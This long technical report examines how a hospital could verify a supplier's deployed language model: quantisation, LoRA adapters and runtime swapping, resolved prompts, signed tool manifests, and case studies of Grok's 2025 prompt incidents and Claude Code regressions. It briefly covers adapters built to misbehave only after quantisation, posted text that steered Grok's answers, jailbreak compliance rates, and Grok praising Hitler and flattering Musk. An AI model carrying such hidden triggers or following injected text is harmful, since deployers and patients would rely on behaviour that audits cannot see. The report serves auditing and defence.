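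The lab then asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. These kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 replies in a separate test with a smaller model.

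Small differences can grow over a long answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. For an ordinary chat model of similar size, it was only 1.71 points in BF16, perhaps because the model's answers were much shorter.

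Kernels that fix the order of operations for every batch size may still give different results on different processors. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels that also avoid this problem by using only one standardised arithmetic operation, which gives the same result on each type of processor.

Even at temperature zero, a different answer does not prove that the supplier changed something. Exact comparison works better in a laboratory. Kaya generated 100 replies twice from each of two small models, with the same weights and software, and every pair matched token for token. After three models were converted from 16 to 8 bits, only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies still matched the originals. Even in a laboratory, exact comparison can mislead. Many replies changed without any significant change in how often the models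 produced harmful content, and the 35% of one model's replies that still matched gave no sign that its weights had changed.

### What quantisation does to accuracy

Most studies find little or no loss in accuracy at 8 bits. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) tested the Llama 3.1 family in *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* and found that FP8 was essentially lossless, while 8-bit integers lowered scores by 1 to 3% per task on average. *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of a model's computation, compared both formats with the 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B. The 8-bit versions lost at most 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and at most 0.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

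The evidence at 4 bits is more mixed. Kadvani and colleagues collected the public measurements for seven models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. On MMLU, 8-bit versions scored within 0.77 points of the originals, and 4-bit integer versions lost 0.43 to 1.43 points. The clearest losses were on GSM8K, where AWQ lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 4.17 points and GPTQ lowered Mistral NeMo's by 4.02.

Many of the smaller differences in the survey could be due to chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). For HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the standard error is about 3.9 points, so the published changes of −3.05 to +6.10 points are weak evidence of quantisation's effect. The test setup can affect scores more than precision does. For example, two publishers' GSM8K scores for the same unquantised Qwen3-14B differ by about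 20 points.

Two other studies disagree about the 4-bit format NF4. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five models on four benchmarks and found no loss above 3.1 points, with overlapping confidence intervals throughout. However, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B all scored lower in NF4 on all four benchmarks, which suggests that the format does cause some loss. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found substantial drops on most tasks for NF4 and four other 4-bit methods, whereas AWQ often stayed within 2.5 to 5% of the original.

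*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) finds that quantisation reduces accuracy more on harder reasoning tasks, although it recommends both W8A8 and 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations as lossless settings. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) show that the loss can depend heavily on the quantisation method. Out of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-4B solved 23 at 16 bits. At 4 bits it solved 15 with plain rounding, 22 with GPTQ and 24 with AWQ. The larger Qwen3-30B solved 26 at 16 bits and 25 or 26 with each 4-bit method.

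A quantised model can also keep its accuracy but take longer to reach an answer. Plain rounding to 4 bits made Qwen3-4B's written reasoning 42.5% longer on average, and the other four methods added 5 to 12%. At 3 bits, one method added 292%. Lian and colleagues timed one benchmark at 285 seconds in 16 bits and 292 seconds in 4 bits, so the extra text cancelled out the faster arithmetic.

### What quantisation does to refusals and bias

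The hospital needs its assistant to leave medical questions to staff, and a test of general knowledge would not show whether it still does. The closest published evidence is about refusals of harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared changes in refusal rates with changes in quality across 51 combinations of model and format. It measured quality mainly by how closely the answers resembled reference texts. In seven of eleven 4-bit models made with AWQ or GPTQ, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality held steady or improved.

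Kaya ran a narrower study with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found changes in both directions.

| Study | Model | Format | Change from the less compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 1B | 4-bit GPTQ | Refused 68.2 points less often |
| Kadadekar | Phi-2 | 4-bit GPTQ | Refused 55.5 points less often |
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit GPTQ | Refused 20.9 points less often |
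| Kadadekar | Six models | Q5_K_M (about 5 bits) | Judged refusals changed by less than 3 points |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit GPTQ | Complied 5.2 points less often |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit plain rounding | Complied 10.3 points less often |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5 3B | 4-bit plain rounding | Harmful output rose from 18.0% to 24.2% |
| Kaya | Qwen3 4B | 4-bit plain rounding | No significant change |

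The two GPTQ results for Llama 3.2 3B have opposite signs. The studies used different prompts and different software to make the 4-bit files, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a record that read "Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ, 4 bits" would describe both models.

In Kaya's study, the plainly rounded Llama model complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), down from 45.0%. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Llama lost the least general capability of the three models by Kaya's measure, but its behaviour on these prompts changed the most. Neither the number of bits per weight nor the loss of capability predicted which models would change.

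To find the cause, Kaya built versions of the Llama and Qwen2.5 models with random errors as large as the real rounding errors. The effects of these random errors averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error pushed the estimated effect the other way, and doubling the real errors made the effect larger. So the direction of the change depended mostly on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between methods and group sizes. The Q4_K_M format, which averages about 5 bits per weight, caused no significant change in either model. Kadadekar also found that Q4_K_M changed judged refusals by less than 3 points, though one of the six models in that format failed the study's overall safety screen.

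Both studies used small models, and other language models did most of the grading. Ferrara found no change in refusals at any quantised level of a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model refused about 98% of harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions, even at roughly one bit per weight.

Ferrara also gave the model open-ended requests in eight languages. An independent judge model found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit, so the rate hardly changed. With a smaller judge from the same family as the tested model, the rate rose from 4.2% to 7.8%, a rise Ferrara treats as provisional. These results are too weak to support Ferrara's claim that increased bias is the principal side effect of quantisation. The study does establish that refusal and multiple-choice tests can miss bias that appears in longer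 answers.

The effects of quantisation also vary by language. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that quantisation typically improved scores on an English stereotype test, but that nearly every method made the models less safe on harmful requests in other languages, with the worst results in Korean. A hospital whose patients write in several languages would need to test the quantised assistant in each of them.

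Developers may also cause such changes on purpose. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation, so approval of the 16-bit model does not carry over to a 4-bit version. The hospital avoided this problem by testing the assistant at 4 bits. But its approval applies only to that 4-bit version, so it would have to repeat its tests if the supplier quantised the checkpoint again with another method or group size.

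## Adapters

The hospital's 4-bit model runs with an adapter trained on booking conversations. The supplier can replace or omit this adapter without changing the quantised checkpoint, so the hospital cannot tell from the checkpoint's digest which adapter is running, if any.

### How a small file changes a large model

Most of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. A layer multiplies its input, a vector x, by a weight matrix W to get Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W as it is and training two much smaller matrices, A and B, alongside it. This method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The layer then computes

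h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r, the adapter's rank, is much smaller than d or k. A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands them to d numbers, and the constant α sets the scale of the result. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the adapter's matrices A and B have 65,536 weights each for this layer. Together they have 131,072, or 0.78% as many as the layer itself.

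The share is usually smaller for a whole model, because developers often adapt only some of its matrices. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a rank-16 adapter for four matrices in each layer of Gemma 2 9B. The adapter has 17.9 million numbers, 0.193% of the total, and takes up about 36 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Because adapters are small, one server can offer many of them with a single copy of the base model. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

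A small adapter can have a large effect. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, achieved 73 to 90% of the reasoning improvement from full fine-tuning in a 32-billion-parameter model. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that rank 1 was also enough to make a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model safer. The booking adapter could therefore affect whether the assistant leaves medical questions to staff, even if the supplier trained it only to book appointments.

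The smallest example comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which reports that training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The gain may be smaller, because the paper elsewhere quotes another study's score of 88.2% for the model without the adapter. But training 13 numbers also raised the model's average on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. The software combines the 13 numbers with fixed random matrices and with directions computed from the base weights, so a digest of the 26 bytes alone would not identify the adapter's effect.

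### Present, loaded and applied

An adapter is present if its file is on the server's disk, loaded if the runtime has copied it into memory, and applied if the runtime uses it to compute a particular reply. An example in SGLang's *LoRA Serving* shows the difference between loaded and applied. It sends the same question twice in one batch, first with an adapter called lora0 and then with none. The server processes both requests with the same base weights, but only the first answer depends on the adapter.

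| State | Where the adapter is | Does it affect the reply? | Digest of the base checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On disk | No | Unchanged |
| Loaded | In the server's memory | Only if the runtime applies it | Unchanged |
| Applied | In the computation of this reply | Yes | Unchanged |

"Loaded" can mean that an adapter is in the computer's main memory or in the graphics processor's memory. SGLang can keep adapters in main memory and copy them to the graphics processor as requests need them. When the space on the processor is full, SGLang by default removes the least recently used adapter. An auditor who read only the graphics processor's memory could miss an adapter that the next request would bring back.

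Large services may also split one request between machines, with one group processing the prompt and another generating the reply. When Nvidia's Dynamo software runs vLLM this way, the operator has to load the adapter on both groups, so inspecting one machine would not be enough.

The runtime may also choose the adapter itself. In vLLM, an operator can assign one adapter to audio and another to images, and the server applies each when a request contains that kind of input. Because vLLM allows only one adapter per request, it applies neither when a request contains both audio and an image.

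vLLM can also apply an adapter only partly or incorrectly, even when the adapter's file matches its digest. One launch setting restricts adapters to chosen types of layer, which saves time but omits what the adapter learned for the other layers. For some mixture-of-experts models, the operator may have to declare how the file arranges the adapter's weights. vLLM does not check this declaration, and a wrong one produces garbage output without any error at loading.

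### Merging an adapter into the weights

Instead of computing the adapter's contribution separately for each request, an operator can add it to the weights once:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The merged matrix W′ has the same size as W, so the model runs as fast as it would without an adapter. The adapter no longer exists as a separate object, and it affects every request. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to the company's fine-tuning library, describes one command that merges an adapter and discards its matrices, and another that keeps them so the operator can undo the merge.

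If the supplier saves the merged model, it becomes a new checkpoint with a new digest. If the supplier merges the adapter only in memory, the file on disk keeps its original digest. An auditor who checked the base file and requested a list of adapters from the runtime might find the correct file and an empty list, even though the adapter affected every reply.

Subtracting an adapter's contribution would restore the original weights in exact arithmetic, but may not at 16 bits because of rounding. Suppose a weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003. In BF16, numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart, so the sum rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961. A digest of the weights in memory would no longer match that of the original weights, even though the supplier had removed the adapter.

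Such rounding also makes a merged model slightly different from one that keeps its adapter separate. Morris and colleagues had to correct for this mismatch in training, because they generated text with merged weights but computed the training updates with the adapter kept separate. They found the remaining difference negligible.

The difference can be larger if the operator also quantises the model. In the earlier 4-bit example, the scale was 0.181 and one weight was 0.08. Suppose the adapter adds 0.02 to that weight. If the operator quantises first, 0.08 becomes 0 and the adapter brings the weight to 0.02. If the operator merges first, the sum is 0.10, which rounds up to 0.181 on the same scale, about nine times the other result even though the base, adapter and bit width are the same.

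### What to record

A complete record of an adapter needs several entries, because each can change while the others stay the same.

| Entry | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the adapter's matrices and settings file | A new version under the old name |
| Digest of the base checkpoint | The same adapter on a different base |
| Scaling: α, r and the formula that combines them | A stronger or weaker effect from the same matrices |
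| Layers to which the runtime applies the adapter | An adapter that works in only some layers |
| Order of combination, with the precision at each step | Merging before quantisation instead of after it |
| Adapter version applied to each request | Replies from the base model alone or from another adapter |

The base model needs its own digest because an adapter's settings file identifies it only by name or path, as Hugging Face documents. If the publisher updates the model under that name, the same adapter may be applied to different weights.

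The scaling formula matters because a common LoRA variant divides α by the square root of r instead of by r. With α = 32 and r = 16, the standard version multiplies the adapter's contribution by 2 and the variant multiplies it by 8. The matrices A and B can be the same in both cases because the settings file determines which formula is used.

An operator who mixes several adapters also has to record their proportions. Hugging Face gives an example that combines two adapters, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, into a third with a new name. Digests of the two originals would not reveal those proportions.

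The runtime's list of models contains little of this information. vLLM's list gives each adapter's name and file location, and can also name its base model, but includes no digests. For the last entry in the table, the supplier would have to log the adapter's digest with every request, because the name in the request may refer to different weights an hour later.

### Changing adapters and weights without a restart

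A supplier could measure all of this when the server starts, but SGLang, like vLLM, can load and remove adapters while the server is running. SGLang's example loads a rank-4 adapter as lora0, removes it, and then loads an unrelated rank-256 adapter for writing database queries under the same name. Hugging Face's *Hotswapping adapters* describes a function that replaces an adapter's weights in a single step and keeps the name.

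In vLLM, a user's request can also cause the server to load an adapter. If the operator has installed a plug-in called a resolver, and a request names an adapter that is not in memory, the resolver looks for it in a local folder or an online repository. The server then loads the adapter, uses it to answer the request, and keeps it available for later requests. The supplier's list of loaded adapters could therefore become outdated without any action by the supplier's staff.

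These features have legitimate uses, such as adding a customer or correcting an adapter without interrupting the service. But if an operator turns on runtime loading in vLLM, the API key that lets a client send messages also lets it load adapters. vLLM's *Security* therefore recommends restricting the loading commands to trusted administrators, for example with a separate proxy server. vLLM also warns against downloading adapters from online repositories in production.

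The commands that replace a model's full weights need similar protection. vLLM's command does not check the API key, and it works only in a developer mode that vLLM tells operators never to turn on in production. SGLang requires an administrator's key, but the related product SGLang-Omni does not by default, according to SGLang's *RL Admin Control*.

Replacing all the weights may leave no new file to check. SGLang can take new weights directly from a training process on the same machine or receive them over a network from other machines, without reading them from disk. An auditor who hashed the files on the server would then find only the old checkpoint. The replacement can also be fast. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) puts the disk method at several minutes for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters and about a terabyte of weights, and presents a faster method that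 sends the weights directly between machines.

A single reply can come from two sets of weights, because SGLang can pause a request, replace the weights and then resume the request. SGLang reports which version label applied to each range of tokens in the reply. With an extra setting, it also reports whether any stored results for the prompt came from older weights. The hospital needs this kind of per-request record, but the labels are text that the operator supplies, not digests of the weights.

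A measurement at startup is therefore reliable only until the first of these changes. The supplier could disable live updates to keep the measurement valid for longer, but the hospital would then need evidence that the updates had stayed disabled.

### Testing an adapter with the base it will use

Even a complete record does not establish that an adapter works properly with a quantised base. Li, Zhu and colleagues show in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) that a test at full precision does not establish this either.

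Their measurements of an ordinary published adapter illustrate the problem. The adapter classifies the sentiment of financial text. With the full-precision base, it scored 95.6 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy. With the base quantised to 4 bits, it scored 95.8 using GPTQ, but only 78.7 using AWQ and 79.2 using plain rounding.

Li and colleagues propose what they call a paired audit. The tester prepares a set of inputs, decides which answers are acceptable for each, and sorts them into groups, such as medical questions and booking requests. The tester then runs the adapter on every input twice, once with the full-precision base and once with the quantised base that the service will use. The prompts are identical and the runtime does no random sampling. For each group c, the audit computes

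H(c) = (answers that were acceptable before quantisation but not after) / (all inputs in the group)

and rejects the combination if H(c) exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance for any group.

Suppose the hospital uses 60 medical questions, and the full-precision assistant correctly refers 55 of them to staff. The quantised assistant gets 9 of those 55 wrong but gets 4 of the other 5 right, for a total of 50. Accuracy falls by only 8.3 percentage points because the corrections offset some of the new errors, but H counts only the new errors, so it is 9/60, or 15%. With a tolerance of 12.5%, the quantised assistant would fail the audit.

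The researchers tried the audit on three tasks with five quantisation methods each, using both ordinary adapters and ones built to misbehave after quantisation. It rejected the bad adapters every time in 14 of 15 combinations and 99% of the time in the other. It wrongly rejected ordinary adapters 4% of the time in one combination, 1% in another and never in the rest. But the tolerance was 12.5% for one task and 50% for the other two, so for those two an adapter could spoil up to half the answers in every group and still pass. These results are therefore little evidence of how well the audit would detect small changes.

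The paired audit also does not count mistakes that occur at both precisions. An assistant that gave medical advice with both bases would have an H of zero, so the hospital would still need its ordinary tests of the 4-bit system. If those tests found failures, the comparison with full precision would help the hospital work out whether quantisation caused them.

Li and colleagues would repeat the audit whenever the deployment's configuration changes. For the hospital, such changes include a new adapter, a new quantisation method or a decision to merge before quantising. The supplier could make any of them without the hospital knowing that another audit was due.

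## System prompts, chat templates and tool manifests

The assistant's behavior can change even when the checkpoint, precision and adapter all match the hospital's records, because a model's answer also depends on the text it receives. The hospital could keep a digest of the system prompt it approved, ask the supplier for a current digest every month, and compare the two. A match would show that the stored instructions had not changed, but they are only part of the resolved prompt.

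### What goes into the resolved prompt

A stored system prompt is often a template with blanks and optional passages that software fills in for each request. xAI publishes such templates for its chatbot Grok, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces the one for Grok 3 in Chinese translation. The software includes a sentence about searching the web only if search is on, and a passage about earlier conversations only if memory is on. These two settings let one file produce four different prompts.

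Some blanks hold information about the user. Willison describes a 2024 analysis in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location.

Text written by strangers can also enter a model's context and change its answers without any edit to the stored prompt. In February 2025 Grok 3 apparently searched posts on the social network X for every response. One user posted an invented word with an instruction to write a haiku, and Grok then answered prompts containing that word with a haiku praising an AI product. In July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and repeated a meme calling it "MechaHitler".

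Suppose the hospital's stored prompt has blanks for the date and for notes from the patient's earlier chats. The supplier's software also adds a page from the hospital's website that seems relevant. Two patients send the same message on consecutive days.

| Part of the resolved prompt | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Stored system prompt | Approved digest | Approved digest |
| Date | 7 December 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
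| Notes from earlier chats | None | "Wants direct answers about symptoms" |
| Page from the website | Opening hours | Exercises for knee pain |
| Tools | Look up a slot, book a slot | Look up a slot, book a slot |
| Message | "Can someone look at my knee next week?" | "Can someone look at my knee next week?" |

The second resolved prompt gives the model a reason to offer medical advice and material to base it on. If the hospital ran its approval tests without notes or web pages, it did not test a prompt like this one.

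The chat template is another source of variation because it can contain its own instructions. Experiments confirm that altering the template can change a model's behaviour, but a digest of the system prompt does not cover the template.

### Hashing the parts or the finished text

The supplier could hash the system prompt, the chat template and the tool list separately, and log the values that fill the blanks. The digest of each fixed part would be the same on every request unless the part changed, so the hospital could compare the digests with the approved ones to see which part had changed. This method doesn't check the software that puts the parts together. If that software shortens a long conversation or inserts an extra instruction, the model receives different input even though every recorded part still matches.

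Hashing the resolved prompt just before the tokenizer receives it would cover such additions and omissions. But almost every request would then have a new digest, with no approved value to compare it with. To check a digest, an auditor would have to rebuild the prompt from the approved parts, the patient's notes and messages, and any retrieved pages. So the supplier would have to keep all of that text, including old copies of web pages, for as long as an auditor might need it.

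Even the digests can expose patients. Suppose someone obtains the log and knows everything in a resolved prompt except which of 10,000 patients wrote it and which of 50 standard reasons they gave for the visit. That leaves 500,000 possible prompts, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds to find the match. The supplier can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each prompt before hashing it and revealing the number only to the auditor. The auditor would still read the conversations selected for checking.

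Using both methods limits the work involved. The supplier would publish digests of the fixed parts, log a protected digest of every resolved prompt, and let an auditor rebuild a random sample of those prompts. If unlisted text entered 1% of requests, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every case. This holds only if the supplier hashed the text the model actually read, which the hospital would need separate evidence to confirm.

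### Tool lists in a standard form

Applications usually describe tools in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. JSON allows several ways to write the same thing. These two lines describe the same simplified tool:

`{"name": "find_slot", "input": "date"}`

`{"input":"date","name":"find_slot"}`

The two lines have different digests because their field order and spacing differ. Canonical JSON removes this problem by sorting the fields by name, dropping optional spaces, and writing each number and special character in one agreed way. This makes the first line identical to the second, so their digests match. Canonical JSON preserves the order of items in a list, so listing the booking tool before the look-up tool would still change the digest unless the supplier also sorted the tools.

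Two tool lists with the same canonical digest are equivalent, but the model may have received different text for each. If the chat template copies the tool descriptions without normalizing their layout, the two lines above produce different resolved prompts. An auditor should hash the canonical form to check which tools the supplier offered, but needs the exact text to reproduce a reply.

The model uses a tool's description in the manifest to decide when to call the tool. If the supplier added "always offer the private clinic first" to the look-up tool's description, the assistant might start to favour that clinic, and the manifest's digest would change.

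The manifest does not cover the program behind the tool. Another company may run the hospital's calendar, and it could change the program to hide Friday appointments or keep copies of what patients write. The name, description, input format and digest would stay the same. The tool's answers enter the resolved prompt, so a change to the remote program can alter what the model reads. The hospital could ask for a digest of the program's code, but it would also need evidence that the remote machine was running that code.

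### A proposal to sign tool requests

Many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP does not require anyone to sign a tool request or check that it is recent. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding both steps. The proposal dates from January 2026 and has since been revised. In the paper, a "manifest" is a record of a single tool request, not the list of available tools.

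When a model generates a tool call, the software records what the user wanted, which model and tool are involved, what access the call needs, and the time. It puts the record into canonical form and checks it against the operator's policy. If the record passes, a protected key store signs its digest. The software verifies the signature before the tool runs, then adds the record to a log. Each new entry changes a digest that covers the whole log, so anyone who kept an earlier digest can detect later tampering.

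The proposal assumes an attacker who can read, delay, repeat and alter messages between the parts of the system, but cannot break the cryptography or steal the signing key. It bounds the attacker's chance of success by

P(attack) ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/T + 2^(−κ)

where λ and κ measure the strength of the signature and the hash, T is the time for which a request stays valid, and ε is the uncertainty in the system's timing. The first and last terms are negligible for modern cryptography. With a validity of 300 seconds, as in the paper's example, and an assumed uncertainty of 3 seconds, the middle term is 1%. This term gets smaller as T grows, which is odd, because a longer validity normally gives an attacker more time to repeat a captured request unless the system also refuses duplicates.

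Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system with three language models and batches of 100 to 50,000 synthetic requests. In four simulated settings, including healthcare and finance, it rejected 98.7 to 99.4% of the invalid requests. Verification took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds on average. They also tested the system with one component switched off at a time.

| Version | Invalid requests accepted | Repeated requests detected | Completeness of audit records |
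|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| No signatures | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| No time check | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| No log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| No canonical form | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

The results are less reliable than the table suggests. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded at any batch size, and the paper attributes many of the failures to delays in spreading news of cancelled keys. A booking service could not tolerate many such failures. The paper's list of settings also has placeholders such as "specify actual scheme" instead of details of the signature method, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly.

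The proposal's exclusions matter more for the hospital. It does not cover insiders, compromised model runtimes or dishonest verification servers. A supplier that changed a tool's description, or the program behind it, could keep signing requests to that tool.

### Grok's prompts in 2025

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies to posts on X. Three incidents in 2025 involved changes to its instructions, and they became known in different ways.

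xAI left Grok's system prompt open to view, and in February several users noticed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed it once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should.

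The reversal may not have restored the old behaviour. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer afterwards. In tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects additional training or some other control on the output. An ordinary model update or different search results could also explain the tests, and the visible prompt could not show which explanation was correct.

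On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) says the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer on the same subject. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

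xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces in full, came late on Thursday. It attributed the behaviour to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt for Grok's replies on X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not edit prompts without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

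The statement did not include the altered text. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* examined the newly published files and found mostly technical instructions, with no trace of the political one. This is consistent with xAI having removed the instruction before publishing the files, but it leaves the public record without the edit that prompted their release.

The July incident is the most useful for judging that record. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a published instruction telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler. It also started calling itself "MechaHitler" (Michigan Public, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*). Observers, including Willison, suspected that the newly published instruction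 was the cause.

xAI gave a different cause. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, the company said that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. This fits Michigan Public's report that Grok appeared to stop giving text answers that afternoon. By removing lines and testing the results, xAI traced the behaviour to three of them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the other two told it to match the tone of the post and reply like a human.

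Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find the first of these lines. The published file had therefore led observers to the wrong instruction, while the instructions that xAI blamed came from code outside the repository. Grok's training may also have contributed. The developer Ian Bicking argued that a prompt edit would not push other companies' models into such behaviour.

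### What a published prompt proves

A public repository is good evidence of what xAI declared and when. It keeps dated versions of each file, and anyone with a copy could notice if the company rewrote the history. But in July 2025 xAI updated the repository by hand, so a prompt could go into service without appearing there. Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would prevent forgotten updates, but instructions added by other code could still be missing. Even a complete file would be only a template, without the user's details or the retrieved posts.

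The repository has been a poor guide to Grok's behaviour since then. In November 2025 Grok flattered Musk extravagantly on X, while the private chatbot gave a more sober answer to a similar question. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reported that the prompts, which xAI had updated three days earlier, contained nothing that clearly explained the flattery. One new line even told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs.

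As of September 2026, xAI's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed no updates to the prompts after 18 November 2025, although other projects on the page had updates from that same September. In March 2026, X investigated racist and hateful posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). In August, Grok produced gibberish, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite, and xAI called it a temporary bug, according to the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026).

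Neither episode is evidence of a secret prompt edit, because users' requests led to the racist posts and a software fault could easily produce gibberish. But outsiders could not tell from the repository whether xAI had kept the same prompts for almost ten months or had stopped publishing new ones.

A chatbot's answers about its own system prompt are unreliable. During the May incident, Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real. That may have been accurate, but a language model can also generate a plausible, false account of its prompt. Statistical tests on many answers are a better way to check whether a given prompt is in use.

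### Three changes to Claude Code

A company can also lose track of the effects of changes it deliberately made and reviewed. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Duration | Would it change the system prompt's digest? |
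|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days | No |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days | No |
| New instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 4 days | Yes |

Anthropic told users about the first change in a message inside the product. It had lowered the default because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen, and it restored the old setting after users said they preferred better answers.

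The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have deleted old reasoning from the conversation once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The resolved prompt was missing text that the model needed, even though nobody had edited the system prompt. A hash of the resolved prompt would have reflected the shortened text, but an auditor would have had to rebuild the full conversation to recognise the error.

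The third change limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic then withdrew the instruction.

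Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times. Two unrelated experiments also hid the reasoning bug from staff, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm its cause. The company has since promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. Other software on the user's side can also change a coding agent's standing instructions, as the security company Check Point reported in *Prompt Adware* (2026).

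One user, Stella Laurenzo, had measured the decline independently. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in that analysis, but the symptoms match closely. Laurenzo could look for such a shift because the files recorded the tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. The hospital sees only the assistant's replies, so it has much less data to check.

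## Checking a running system against its manifest

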